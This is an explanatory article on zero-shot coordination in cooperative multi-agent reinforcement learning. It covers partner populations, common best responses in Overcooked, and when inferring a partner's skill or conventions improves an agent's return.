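# Common and partner-conditioned best responses in zero-shot coordination, and whether to infer a partner's skill

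## Working with a partner never met in training

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that can cooperate with a partner it did not train with. The partner may be a person or another program, and the two succeed or fail together. Driverless cars from different manufacturers face this problem when they meet at a junction, and a household robot would face it in every new home. Researchers mostly study it in simple video games, where they can train agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward for success) and then pair them with new partners.

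A designer can train the agent with many simulated partners and have it always play the way that does best on average across them. Alternatively, the agent can estimate something about its current partner, such as the partner's skill at the task, and adapt its play. Researchers disagree about how much the estimate helps and what the agent should estimate.

### The game and the best response

The formal setting is a two-player game with a shared reward. At each time step, both players choose an action, and the current state and the two actions together determine the next state and the reward. A policy gives the probability of each action. A static policy depends only on the current state, so it treats all partners alike in the same state. A history-dependent policy has a memory, so its actions can depend on what the partner has done so far.

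The agent under training is the ego agent. Its expected return with a given partner is the total reward the pair can expect over one episode, that is, one complete game. In a notation close to that of Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*:

$$J(\pi_{\text{ego}}, \pi_{\text{partner}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t^{\text{ego}}, a_t^{\text{partner}})\right]$$

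Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, the two $a_t$ are the players' actions, $R$ is the reward and $H$ is the last step. The expectation averages over randomness in the game and in both policies. A best response to a partner is the policy with the highest $J$ when the partner's policy is fixed.

The simplest way to train the ego agent is self-play, in which it practises with a copy of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why that success does not carry over to games with a shared reward. An opponent's mistake in a contest can only raise the agent's score, whereas a partner's mistake lowers the reward for both players. In the paper's illustrative game, an agent that assumes its partner is perfect tries for a reward of 8, and gets 1 when the partner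 takes the wrong branch.

Two players can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes two robots that avoid a collision only if both swerve left or both swerve right. By chance, some training runs produce robots that swerve left and others produce robots that swerve right, and robots from the same run never crash. Robots from separate runs crash half the time when paired. Each has learned a convention, an arbitrary choice among equally good ways of coordinating, and had no practice with the alternative during self-play.

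### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the original definition of zero-shot coordination. Designers who all know the game build their agents separately and cannot agree on strategies. The agents then play together once and cannot update their policies after training. The definition also assumes that the partner's designer was preparing an agent to play with unfamiliar partners.

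Ad hoc teamwork, a related problem that was named earlier, drops that last assumption. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) asked for an agent that could join teammates it knew nothing about, including old programs that nobody can change any more. Their proposed test draws a competent team from a pool, replaces a random member with the candidate agent, and adds up the scores over many draws. In one of their examples, a pick-up game of football, a good newcomer notices whether the others are better or worse players and goes to the ball more often if they are worse. Judging a teammate's skill has therefore been part of the problem from the beginning. The paper also describes the finished agent as a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for telling which class it has met.

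A game with ten levers shows how much the two problems can differ. Two strangers each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point, or 0.9 for one of the ten. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Agents from self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers. With a partner from a population of such agents, the ego agent can only guess among the nine, which scores 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. But if both designers are preparing their agents for strangers, both can see that the 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so their agents both pull it and score 0.9 every time.

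Treutlein and colleagues use this game to argue that ad hoc teamwork amounts to finding a best response to a distribution of teammates, whereas zero-shot coordination means finding policies that all designers could arrive at independently. By that standard, most work with simulated partners is ad hoc teamwork, though researchers usually call it zero-shot coordination. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) treat the two names as synonyms in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

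"Zero-shot" also has two uses, and the difference matters for any claim about adaptation. In the strict use, the ego agent has had no contact with the partner before the evaluated episode. In the loose use, the agent may draw on whole episodes it has already played with the partner, as long as its parameters, the numbers in its neural network that training sets, stay fixed. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has "zero-shot" in its title, but its agent re-estimates the partner's skill at the start of each episode from earlier play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) calls PECAN's method "few-shot". *CooT* (2025), whose agent adapts from its interaction history, avoids the confusion by reporting the first episode separately from averages over the first five and the first ten. Both uses allow adaptation within an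 episode, since a history-dependent policy with frozen parameters can still change what it does in response to the partner's actions.

### Overcooked

Most of the evidence comes from one game, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* built by Carroll and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues say that over 700 papers use it for zero-shot coordination. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup they deliver earns the team 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out, but a cook can hold only one thing at a time. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it.

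Five kitchens have become standard.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | Movement, since they easily block each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | A room for each cook; one has onions close to the pots, the other has the serving area close by | Who fills the pots and who delivers |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
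| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes in one room, pots and serving area in the other | Everything, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop round a counter | Direction of travel, and whether to pass onions across the counter, which is faster than carrying them round |

Coordination Ring poses a version of the swerving robots' problem. Carroll's self-play agents usually worked with only one direction of travel for each part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Policies in the partner population that Zhang's group trained more recently also differ in direction. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some go up (clockwise) and others go right (anticlockwise).

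Scores from different studies are hard to compare because episodes differ in length. Episodes last 400 steps in Carroll's study, 540 with artificial partners and 300 with people in Strouse's, and 200 with people in Zhang's. Gessler and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) takes up. A stranger often leads the agent into states it never visited in training, and a low score may reflect that unfamiliarity more than any failure to coordinate. A newer version of the game, OvercookedV2, makes adaptation more necessary by limiting what each cook can see and adding chance events, but the five original kitchens remain the usual test.

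### Building a partner population

Designers usually prepare the ego agent for strangers in two stages. They first train a partner population, a set of simulated partners that should differ from one another in the ways strangers do. They then freeze those partners, so that only the ego agent learns, and train it to score well with a partner drawn from the population for each episode. A single policy trained for the highest average return over the whole population is a common best response.

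Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, gets its variety cheaply. The researchers ran self-play 32 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. Each run lasted a billion steps, and they saved a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million. From the hundred checkpoints of a run they kept three:

- the untrained network, as a partner with low skill;
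- the checkpoint whose reward came closest to half that of the finished agent, as an average partner;
- the finished agent, as an expert.

That makes 96 partners. The seeds supply different conventions, and the checkpoints supply different skill levels without extra training. "Skill" here means how far self-play had progressed. An untrained network is a crude substitute for a human beginner, because the beginner already knows to walk towards the onions. Zhang and colleagues still use early, middle and late checkpoints.

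Separate seeds do not guarantee separate behaviour, since several runs may arrive at the same routine. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore reward variety directly. They take the average policy of the $n$ partners in a state $s$ and compute its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the possible actions:

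$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi^{(i)}(a \mid s), \qquad \text{PE}(s) = -\sum_{a} \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\,\log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

Each partner then trains in self-play on the reward $R(s,a) - \alpha \log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$. An action that is rare in the population earns a larger bonus, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. Zhao's group began with a fuller measure, the average entropy of the individual policies plus the average divergence between every pair of them. They proved that population entropy never exceeds this measure. Population entropy is also quicker to compute, because the work grows with $n$ rather than $n^2$, and it is bounded, while the pairwise divergence is not.

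With this shortcut, the bonus can produce randomness where the designer wanted different strategies. Suppose two partners reach a fork in a path. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is half and half, with an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If both toss a coin, the entropy is the same, although the partners are identical. In Counter Circuit, Zhao's population had an entropy of 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 with $\alpha$ at 0.04. The maximum for six actions is $\ln 6$, about 1.792, so at that setting the average policy was close to uniformly random.

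Zhang and colleagues measured how much the policies in a population differ from one another after subtracting the randomness of each policy. Across the five kitchens, populations of eight agents trained with Maximum Entropy scored modestly higher than those trained with Fictitious Co-Play (0.336 against 0.309). In Forced Coordination, the Maximum Entropy population scored lower (0.200 against 0.281), and two of its agents were almost indistinguishable.

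Zhao's method also changes the second stage. If partners are drawn uniformly, the ego agent can earn most of its reward with easy partners and neglect the difficult ones. The method therefore ranks partners by how badly the ego agent currently does with them, and draws each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to a power $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero makes the draws uniform again. Among other groups, Ni and colleagues give each partner its own randomly altered reward in training. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train a single self-play agent, rather than a population, across a very large number of different kitchens.

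### Who plays the stranger

Held-out seeds are the cheapest test partners. In cross-play, researchers take two runs, $A$ and $B$, of the same algorithm with different seeds, exchange the partners, and average the two returns:

$$J_{\text{XP}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\big]$$

Here $A_1$ is the policy that run $A$ produced for the first role, $B_2$ is the policy that run $B$ produced for the second, and so on. If the swerving robots earn 1 for passing and 0 for crashing, they score 1 in self-play and 0.5 in cross-play.

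A harder test uses the same calculation but takes $A$ and $B$ from different training methods. In the lever game, two agents that both choose the 0.9 lever score 0.9 in ordinary cross-play but zero with any self-play agent, so agents that do well with others trained by the same method can fail completely with agents trained by another. Studies differ in how unfamiliar these partners are. Ni and colleagues report their results under this heading, but their held-out partners came from the same procedure as their training partners, with different random rewards.

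A human proxy is a model that imitates recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues made theirs by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each state. They recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen, then used half the recordings to make a model for use in training and the other half to make a separate proxy for testing. The proxies sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in one place. The proxies played noticeably worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Many later proxies were trained on the same recordings. Zhang's test proxy for Forced Coordination was trained on three games.

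Studies with people are smaller and differ in design. Carroll's study had 60 participants, each of whom played with only one type of agent. Strouse's 114 participants played 20 one-minute episodes with agents from every training method and said which partners they preferred. Zhang's 73 participants played one episode with an agent from each of six methods, in one of two kitchens. Unlike a cloned proxy, people also learn the agent's habits during the game and work around them. Carroll's group suspected that this was why self-play agents fell less far behind with real people than with the proxy. A good score with people may therefore be partly due to the person's adaptation as well as the agent's.

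## What a common best response is and what knowing the partner is worth

Training an ego agent with a frozen partner population means solving a single optimisation problem. Let $P(p)$ be the probability of meeting partner $p$, which is 1/96 for every partner in Fictitious Co-Play. The common best response is the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{\text{common}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{p} P(p)\, J(\pi, p)$$

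It is "common" because every partner gets the same policy. It need not be the best response to any of them.

Designers of agents that will work with people would like $P$ to be the distribution of human policies. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) states the goal as maximizing expected return over this distribution. Because it is unknown, designers use the simulated population instead, and a policy that is optimal for the population is optimal for people only to the extent that the population resembles them.

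The formula also does not specify which policies $\pi$ ranges over. Static policies are a small subset of history-dependent ones, and a common best response can adapt only if the designer searches the larger set.

### The value of knowing the partner

Suppose someone told the ego agent before each episode exactly which partner it had. The agent could then play the best response to that partner, and its average return would be the average of the per-partner maxima. This is never lower than the return of the common best response:

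$$\sum_{p} P(p)\, \max_{\pi} J(\pi, p) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} \sum_{p} P(p)\, J(\pi, p)$$

To prove it, take any policy $\pi$. With each partner $p$, its return $J(\pi, p)$ is at most $\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', p)$, the return of the best response to $p$. The inequality still holds after averaging over partners, and because $\pi$ can be any policy, it holds for the one with the highest average return.

The difference between the two sides is the value of knowing the partner, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It equals the average regret of the common best response, which is the lowest of any policy. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines regret as the gap between the best return possible with a partner and the return the policy gets.

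A small example makes this concrete. Half the partners are skilled and half are unskilled. In each round the ego agent either shares the work or does it alone, with these rewards:

| | Skilled partner | Unskilled partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the work | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Work alone | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Best choice for each partner | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best static policy shares the work and averages 6. Randomising between the two actions averages between 5.5 and 6, so it does not help. An informed agent shares with skilled partners and works alone with unskilled ones, which averages 7.5, so knowing the partner is worth 1.5 per round.

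Knowing the partner is worth nothing exactly when a single policy is a best response to every partner the agent might meet. Regret is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the common best response has no regret with any partner. Even then, the team's score can differ greatly between partners. If working alone when paired with an unskilled partner scored 1 instead of 5, sharing would be the right choice with everyone. The team would still score 8 points more with a skilled partner, but a perfect skill estimate would be worth nothing because it would never change what the agent does.

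Even when knowing the partner is worth a lot, the agent may be unable to obtain that gain. In the lever game with partners from self-play, knowing the partner raises the average score from 1/9 to 1, a gain of 8/9, but the agent has to choose before it has seen its partner do anything. With $n$ pulls and a partner who always chooses the same lever, the agent could guess once, see which lever the partner chose, and match it from then on, for an average total of $1/9 + (n-1)$.

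### Average and worst case

A strategy with a good average can still do very poorly with some partners. In the example, sharing earns only 2 with an unskilled partner, whereas working alone never earns less than 5. A designer who cares most about the worst case would have the agent work alone and accept an average of 5.5. Villin's group gives surgery as a case where performance must never fall below some threshold.

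Their method treats training as a contest between the ego agent, which adjusts its policy, and an adversary, which adjusts the probabilities of the partners. In one version, the adversary looks for the partners with whom the agent scores lowest. If no policy can score well with some partners, the adversary can keep choosing them and the agent learns nothing. In a second version, the adversary maximises regret instead. It then avoids those partners, because they cause no regret when no other policy would have done better. However, computing regret requires an estimate of the best response to every partner.

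Minimising the largest regret gives a third answer in the example. Always sharing has a regret of 3 with unskilled partners, and always working alone has a regret of 4 with skilled ones. An agent that shares with probability 4/7 has a regret of 12/7, about 1.7, with both kinds of partner, and an average return of about 5.8.

Villin and colleagues first tested the objectives on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game small enough for exact calculation. Players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. They used nine hand-written partners, including one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move. They then sampled 512 unfamiliar partners that behaved similarly to the nine.

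| Objective in training | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (common best response) | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 |
| Highest minimum | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 |

Each policy scored highest on its own objective in training. With unfamiliar partners, the common best response no longer had the highest average, because it is optimal only for the distribution it trained on. The adversary for the policy with the highest minimum had settled on the partner that always defects, so that policy rarely trained with cooperative partners and did not learn how to respond to them.

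In the same study's cooking experiment, the agents were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and they trained with ten partners in two kitchens. The policy trained for the highest average score averaged 209.7 with its training partners, while the policy trained for the highest minimum averaged 266.9 with the same partners. By definition, no policy can beat the true common best response on that average, so training had not found it. Researchers often call the network this training produces a "best response", but the term describes the training goal, and the network may fall short of it.

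Many methods mix the two objectives. The rank-based sampling that Zhao and colleagues introduced draws difficult partners more often, and Lou and colleagues apply it to groups of partners with similar skill. As the exponent $\beta$ grows, it draws the group with the lowest average return almost every time, which they describe as a smooth approximation of maximising the minimum. In the example, unskilled partners give the lower return whichever action the agent takes, so strong prioritisation would keep choosing them and teach the agent to work alone with everyone.

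### How accurate an estimate has to be

A real agent has to estimate the partner's skill and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a classifier labels the partner before a single round, and is right with probability $q$ for both types. An agent that obeys the label earns $10q + 6(1-q) = 6 + 4q$ with a skilled partner and $5q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 3q$ with an unskilled one. Its average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 4q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 3q) = 4 + 3.5q$$

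A perfect classifier gives 7.5, as before. A coin toss gives 5.75, less than the 6 from always sharing without a classifier. Following the label beats always sharing only if $q$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

To see where the threshold comes from, let $b$ be the probability the agent assigns to the partner being skilled. Sharing has an expected reward of $2 + 8b$ and working alone has $5 + b$, so sharing is better whenever $b$ is above 3/7. The agent starts with $b$ at one half. The label "unskilled" lowers $b$ to $1 - q$, which is below 3/7 only when $q$ is above 4/7. With a weaker classifier, the agent should share even after that label, because the partner is still likely enough to be skilled.

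An agent that treats the label as evidence rather than an instruction therefore never averages less than 6. It can also combine weak evidence. A single label with 55% accuracy should not change its action, but two "unskilled" labels with independent errors lower $b$ to about 0.40, low enough that working alone is better.

The threshold also depends on the mix of partners. If 70% are skilled, always sharing earns 7.6 and obeying the label earns $4.8 + 3.7q$, so the classifier needs an accuracy of about 76%. The threshold depends too on how many points each mistake loses, which is 4 for calling a skilled partner unskilled and 3 for the reverse. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an estimate will help, because the same accuracy can help with one population and hurt with another.

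### How an average over partners leads to inference

Most evidence about a stranger comes from playing with them. Suppose the example runs for ten rounds with the same partner, and one round of sharing reveals the partner's type. An agent with a memory shares in the first round and then makes the right choice in the other nine. It earns 100 with a skilled partner and $2 + 9 \times 5 = 47$ with an unskilled one, for an average of 73.5. The static policy averages 60, and an agent that knew the type from the start would average 75.

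Of all history-dependent policies, the one that shares once and then reacts has the highest average return over the population, so it is a common best response by the definition above. It also adapts to its partner, without the agent needing an instruction to identify them. Being a common best response conflicts with being adaptive only if the policy is static or if training fails to find the best policy with memory.

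This holds in general. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$: all the states so far and both players' actions. A history-dependent policy can choose a separate action after each history. To maximise its average return, it must choose the action with the highest expected future return given that history, and that expectation is a weighted average over partners. The weight on partner $p$ is $b_t(p)$, the probability of $p$ given $h_t$. The weights start at $P(p)$ and change after each of the partner's actions by Bayes' rule:

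$$b_{t+1}(p) = \frac{b_t(p)\; p(a_t^{\text{partner}} \mid s_t)}{\sum_{p'} b_t(p')\; p'(a_t^{\text{partner}} \mid s_t)}$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that partner $p$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The rules of the game and the ego agent's own choices contribute the same factor for every candidate partner, so they cancel. Suppose a skilled partner holding an onion heads for the pot with probability 0.8, and an unskilled one does so with probability 0.2. If the ego agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the partner is skilled, seeing the partner head for the pot once raises that belief to 0.8, and seeing it again raises it to about 0.94.

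The same reasoning gives an equation for the best achievable future return, $V$, as a function of the state and the belief:

$$V(s, b) = \max_{a} \sum_{p} b(p) \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s) \Big[ R(s, a, a') + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a')\, V(s', b') \Big]$$

The partner's action is $a'$, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $b'$ is the updated belief. In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) call the combination of state and belief a hyper-state. They call a policy that solves this problem Bayes-optimal, meaning that it adapts to strangers from a given population as well as possible. Their framework also covers partners with memory, whose action probabilities depend on the history as well as the current state. The equation can be solved exactly only for the smallest problems.

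Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, can avoid the calculation. Each partner counts as a task. The designer draws a partner, hides its identity, resets the agent's memory, and trains the agent on reward. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why this is enough. Among training episodes that begin with a given history, partners who tend to produce that history appear more often, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns what works best after that history therefore learns what works best under the correct belief about the partner, without calculating that belief explicitly. Ortega and colleagues caution that, in the simpler problem of prediction, the optimal mixture of hypotheses is adaptive and "not a static average predictor".

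The argument assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the network's memory is large enough. The memory can hold a summary instead of the whole history. For example, predicting the tosses of a biased coin requires only the counts of heads and tails so far, and an agent facing a fixed set of partners with static policies needs only the current state and its belief about which partner it has. But the number of histories a network must learn to handle can still grow exponentially with episode length. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that trained networks nearly reach the Bayes-optimal solution on small prediction and betting tasks.

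### Paying for information

In the ten-round example, sharing has the highest expected reward in the first round and also reveals whether the partner is skilled. If only a quarter of partners are skilled, sharing has an expected first-round reward of 4, against 5.25 for working alone. An agent that always works alone earns 52.5 over ten rounds. If it instead shares in the first round, it gives up 1.25 there but gains an average of 1 in each later round, because it can keep sharing with skilled partners, and it earns 60.25 in total. Sharing first earns more than always working alone if the partnership lasts at least three rounds. In a shorter one, the Bayes-optimal agent works alone and doesn't learn whether its partner is skilled.

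An agent can keep an accurate belief about its partner and still use it badly. QMDP, a common shortcut for decision problems with partly hidden states (POMDPs), assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. Here the hidden part is the partner's type. With a quarter of partners skilled, an agent using QMDP expects to learn the partner's type by the second round whatever it does, so it works alone in the first round because that gives a higher reward. This reveals nothing about the partner, so the agent makes the same calculation again each round and ends with 52.5.

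QMDP also overestimates what the agent can earn, putting the value at 61.5. Full knowledge would give 62.5. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that this ordering holds in general, with the exact value lowest, QMDP's estimate above it and the full-knowledge value highest.

Another shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one partner type at random according to its belief and acts as if the draw were correct. If half the partners are skilled, this agent works alone in the first round half the time, and learns nothing when it does. If it redraws each round until it has shared once, it averages about 71.5 over ten rounds, 2 points less than the Bayes-optimal agent. The loss can be much larger. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) compared the two strategies on a grid where an agent had to find a hidden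 goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible squares in order, and from the second episode it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. A posterior-sampling agent repeatedly picked a square and walked straight to it, often over ground it had already covered, and needed six episodes to do as well.

### Static response, memory and an explicit partner variable

These results separate three designs that discussions of zero-shot coordination often run together.

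A static common response has no memory of its partner, but it may still behave differently with different partners because they lead it into different states. In Overcooked, for example, an empty pot late in the episode reflects what the partner has or has not done, and even a static policy can respond to it.

A common response with memory maximises the same average, but can use everything the partner has done during the episode. Strouse and colleagues gave the Fictitious Co-Play agent a recurrent network, so its policy is of this kind. Ni and colleagues accept that such an agent can infer its partner implicitly, but object that training may settle on a static generalist because that is easier to learn.

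The third design adds an explicit partner variable, such as a skill label, a belief over types or a list of numbers summarising the partner's behaviour. The policy either takes this variable as input or uses it to choose among several specialised policies.

A label computed only from the current episode cannot raise the best achievable return. A policy that computes the label from the history and acts on it is itself history-dependent, so the best history-dependent policy does at least as well. The label can also discard information. Suppose the agent got a 90% accurate label from the first of the ten rounds and acted on it for the remaining nine without revising it. It would earn about 70.4 and could not correct a mistake that became obvious in the third round. A label that records only skill also omits the partner's conventions, which may differ between equally skilled partners.

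The argument for an explicit variable is therefore mostly about training. Zintgraf and colleagues compared all three designs in a treasure hunt on a 10-by-10 grid, where two players collect coloured coins and take them to the matching bank. Two of the possible partners each collected only one colour, and the third alternated. The ego agent did best by working out which coins its partner would go for and collecting the others. A policy that was trained to do well on average and could not adapt scored 1.3. A recurrent network trained on reward alone scored 7.7. Their own method, MeLIBA, learns a belief by predicting the partner's future actions and gives that belief to the policy. It scored 10.1.

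So memory accounted for most of the improvement, and the explicit belief added 2.4 points. Since the recurrent network had access to the same history, the belief must have helped by making learning easier. A simple classifier could predict the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's belief, but only partly from the recurrent network's memory. The partners were three short hand-written programs, so the size of the gain may not carry over to more varied partners.

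The gain disappeared in a simpler test, the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Depending on its type, the opponent swerved only after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The Bayes-optimal strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its type, and then to take advantage of it. Both the recurrent network and MeLIBA learned this strategy within the 13 rounds of each game. A rival method that gave its policy a random sample from the belief, instead of the belief itself, did poorly, although it matched MeLIBA in the treasure hunt.

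An explicit variable can raise the ceiling only if it brings in information from outside the episode. PECAN's skill estimate does this because it draws on earlier games with the same partner, and so does a person telling the agent that they have never played before. In the ten-round example, such information is worth at most 1.5 points to an agent with a good memory and 15 points to a static one.

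## The argument that a common best response does not adapt

Designers of partner-conditioned agents often start from the complaint that a single policy trained for the highest average return treats all partners alike. Lou and colleagues pressed the point in these terms when they introduced PECAN, and Ni and colleagues have since developed it. The complaint justifies an explicit partner variable only if four claims hold:

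1. Partners differ in ways that change the best response.
2. Training for the average return produces a static generalist.
3. That generalist does badly with unfamiliar partners.
4. A partner variable is the right remedy.

### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar states

An agent that fails with a stranger may have needed a different strategy for that partner, or it may have reached a state it never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, and pressing it lights the even-numbered bulb for a cat or the odd-numbered bulb for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong.

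The bulb reveals the answer whichever button Alice prefers, so one policy is a best response to every Alice, and Bob gains nothing by knowing which Alice he is playing with. Pairs trained by self-play still failed when the researchers swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

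The same researchers then measured how much of the difficulty in Overcooked is of this kind. For each kitchen, they trained ten self-play agents using networks without memory, then another ten with a change to the states from which games started. Ten times during training, they paired these agents with one another, saved every tenth state from those games, and had each agent practise from randomly chosen saved states. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself, but it now experienced the situations that strangers create.

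| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: stranger | With saved states: own partner | With saved states: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did as well with strangers as with their own partners. In the other three, training from the saved states raised the score with strangers by 55 to 102 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar states, so the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

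Forced Coordination supports them most clearly, since the gap between scores with own partners and with strangers shrank from 61 points to 8. Coordination Ring is less clear, because a gap of 71 points remains. This is partly because some of the retrained agents found faster routines with their own partners, worth around 300 points. With strangers, the retrained agents scored nearly the 214 points that ordinary self-play agents score with their own partners. But Coordination Ring is also the kitchen where both cooks must walk in the same direction, so some of the remaining gap may be a real clash of conventions.

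The experiment provides limited evidence about partners in general. It included only fully trained partners, so it cannot show whether beginners and experts require different responses. Both agents in each retrained pair had also practised from the wider range of states, so either could recover when the other did something unexpected. A partner that sticks rigidly to one routine would be harder to work with.

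Other evidence on the original kitchens is mixed. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) paired members of a varied population with one another and found distinct clusters of playing style in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but more uniform behaviour in the other three kitchens. However, it identified the clusters from the pairs' scores, and a low score can result from an unfamiliar state as easily as from a different strategy. This can be misleading in Forced Coordination, where some pairs of ordinary self-play agents averaged less than one soup, yet practice from more states removed nearly all of the difference.

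People seem to differ in their conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring and used a classifier to identify which learned convention best matched each situation. No single convention accounted for all the situations. The researchers say their method, CoMeDi, succeeded both because it had learned several human-like conventions and because it coped better when people departed from them. Partner differences and unfamiliar states therefore both matter with people, but the scores alone do not show how much each contributes.

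### The signalling game

The clearest evidence that training produces a static generalist comes from a game that Ni and colleagues designed for the purpose. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, A to D. Bob then guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Either player can instead bail out of the round for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after every round.

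Pairs that train together settle on a private code. One Alice may send A, B, C and D for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another sends A, C, B and D. There are 24 such codes, and a simple calculation shows what Bob could earn with a stranger if all of them were equally likely:

- If Bob assumes one particular code, he is right a quarter of the time and averages −8 over the game.
- If he has no memory, he cannot learn the code, so his best policy is to bail out of every round and score 0.
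- If he has a memory, he can bail out when a signal is new and guess when he has seen it before. After three different signals he can work out the fourth by elimination, so he gives up only three rounds and scores about 13.
- If he knows the code from the start, he scores 16.

Any Bob who can remember a few rounds can therefore get most of the value of knowing his partner. He also does not have to give up reward for this information, since he learns the number even when he bails out.

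The researchers used the Maximum Entropy method to produce a pool of Alices and kept a separate set for testing. They compared a single Bob trained as a best response to the whole pool with a method that chooses among specialist Bobs based on how Alice behaves. They also tested a Bob picked at random from the pool and, as an upper bound, the Bob who had trained with the test Alice. The single best response did about as well as the specialists when the pool was small, but fell further behind as the pool grew.

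Ni and colleagues explain this as a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though a much better one exists. To adapt, a network has to learn several strategies and remember enough about its partner to choose between them. A generalist policy is easier to learn and already gets a reasonable return, so training may stop there. They add that adaptation gets harder to learn as the pool becomes larger and more varied.

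The payoffs in the signalling game make this plausible. Guessing is worthwhile only if Bob is right more than half the time, so a Bob who has begun to use his memory but often makes mistakes can score worse than one who always bails out. Training would then push him back towards bailing out.

The conclusion is weakened because the paper does not specify whether the single best response had a memory, although it specifies recurrent networks for the models that predict a partner's intentions. Without a memory, Bob would be static by construction, and the result would not be evidence of what training on the average does to an agent that could adapt.

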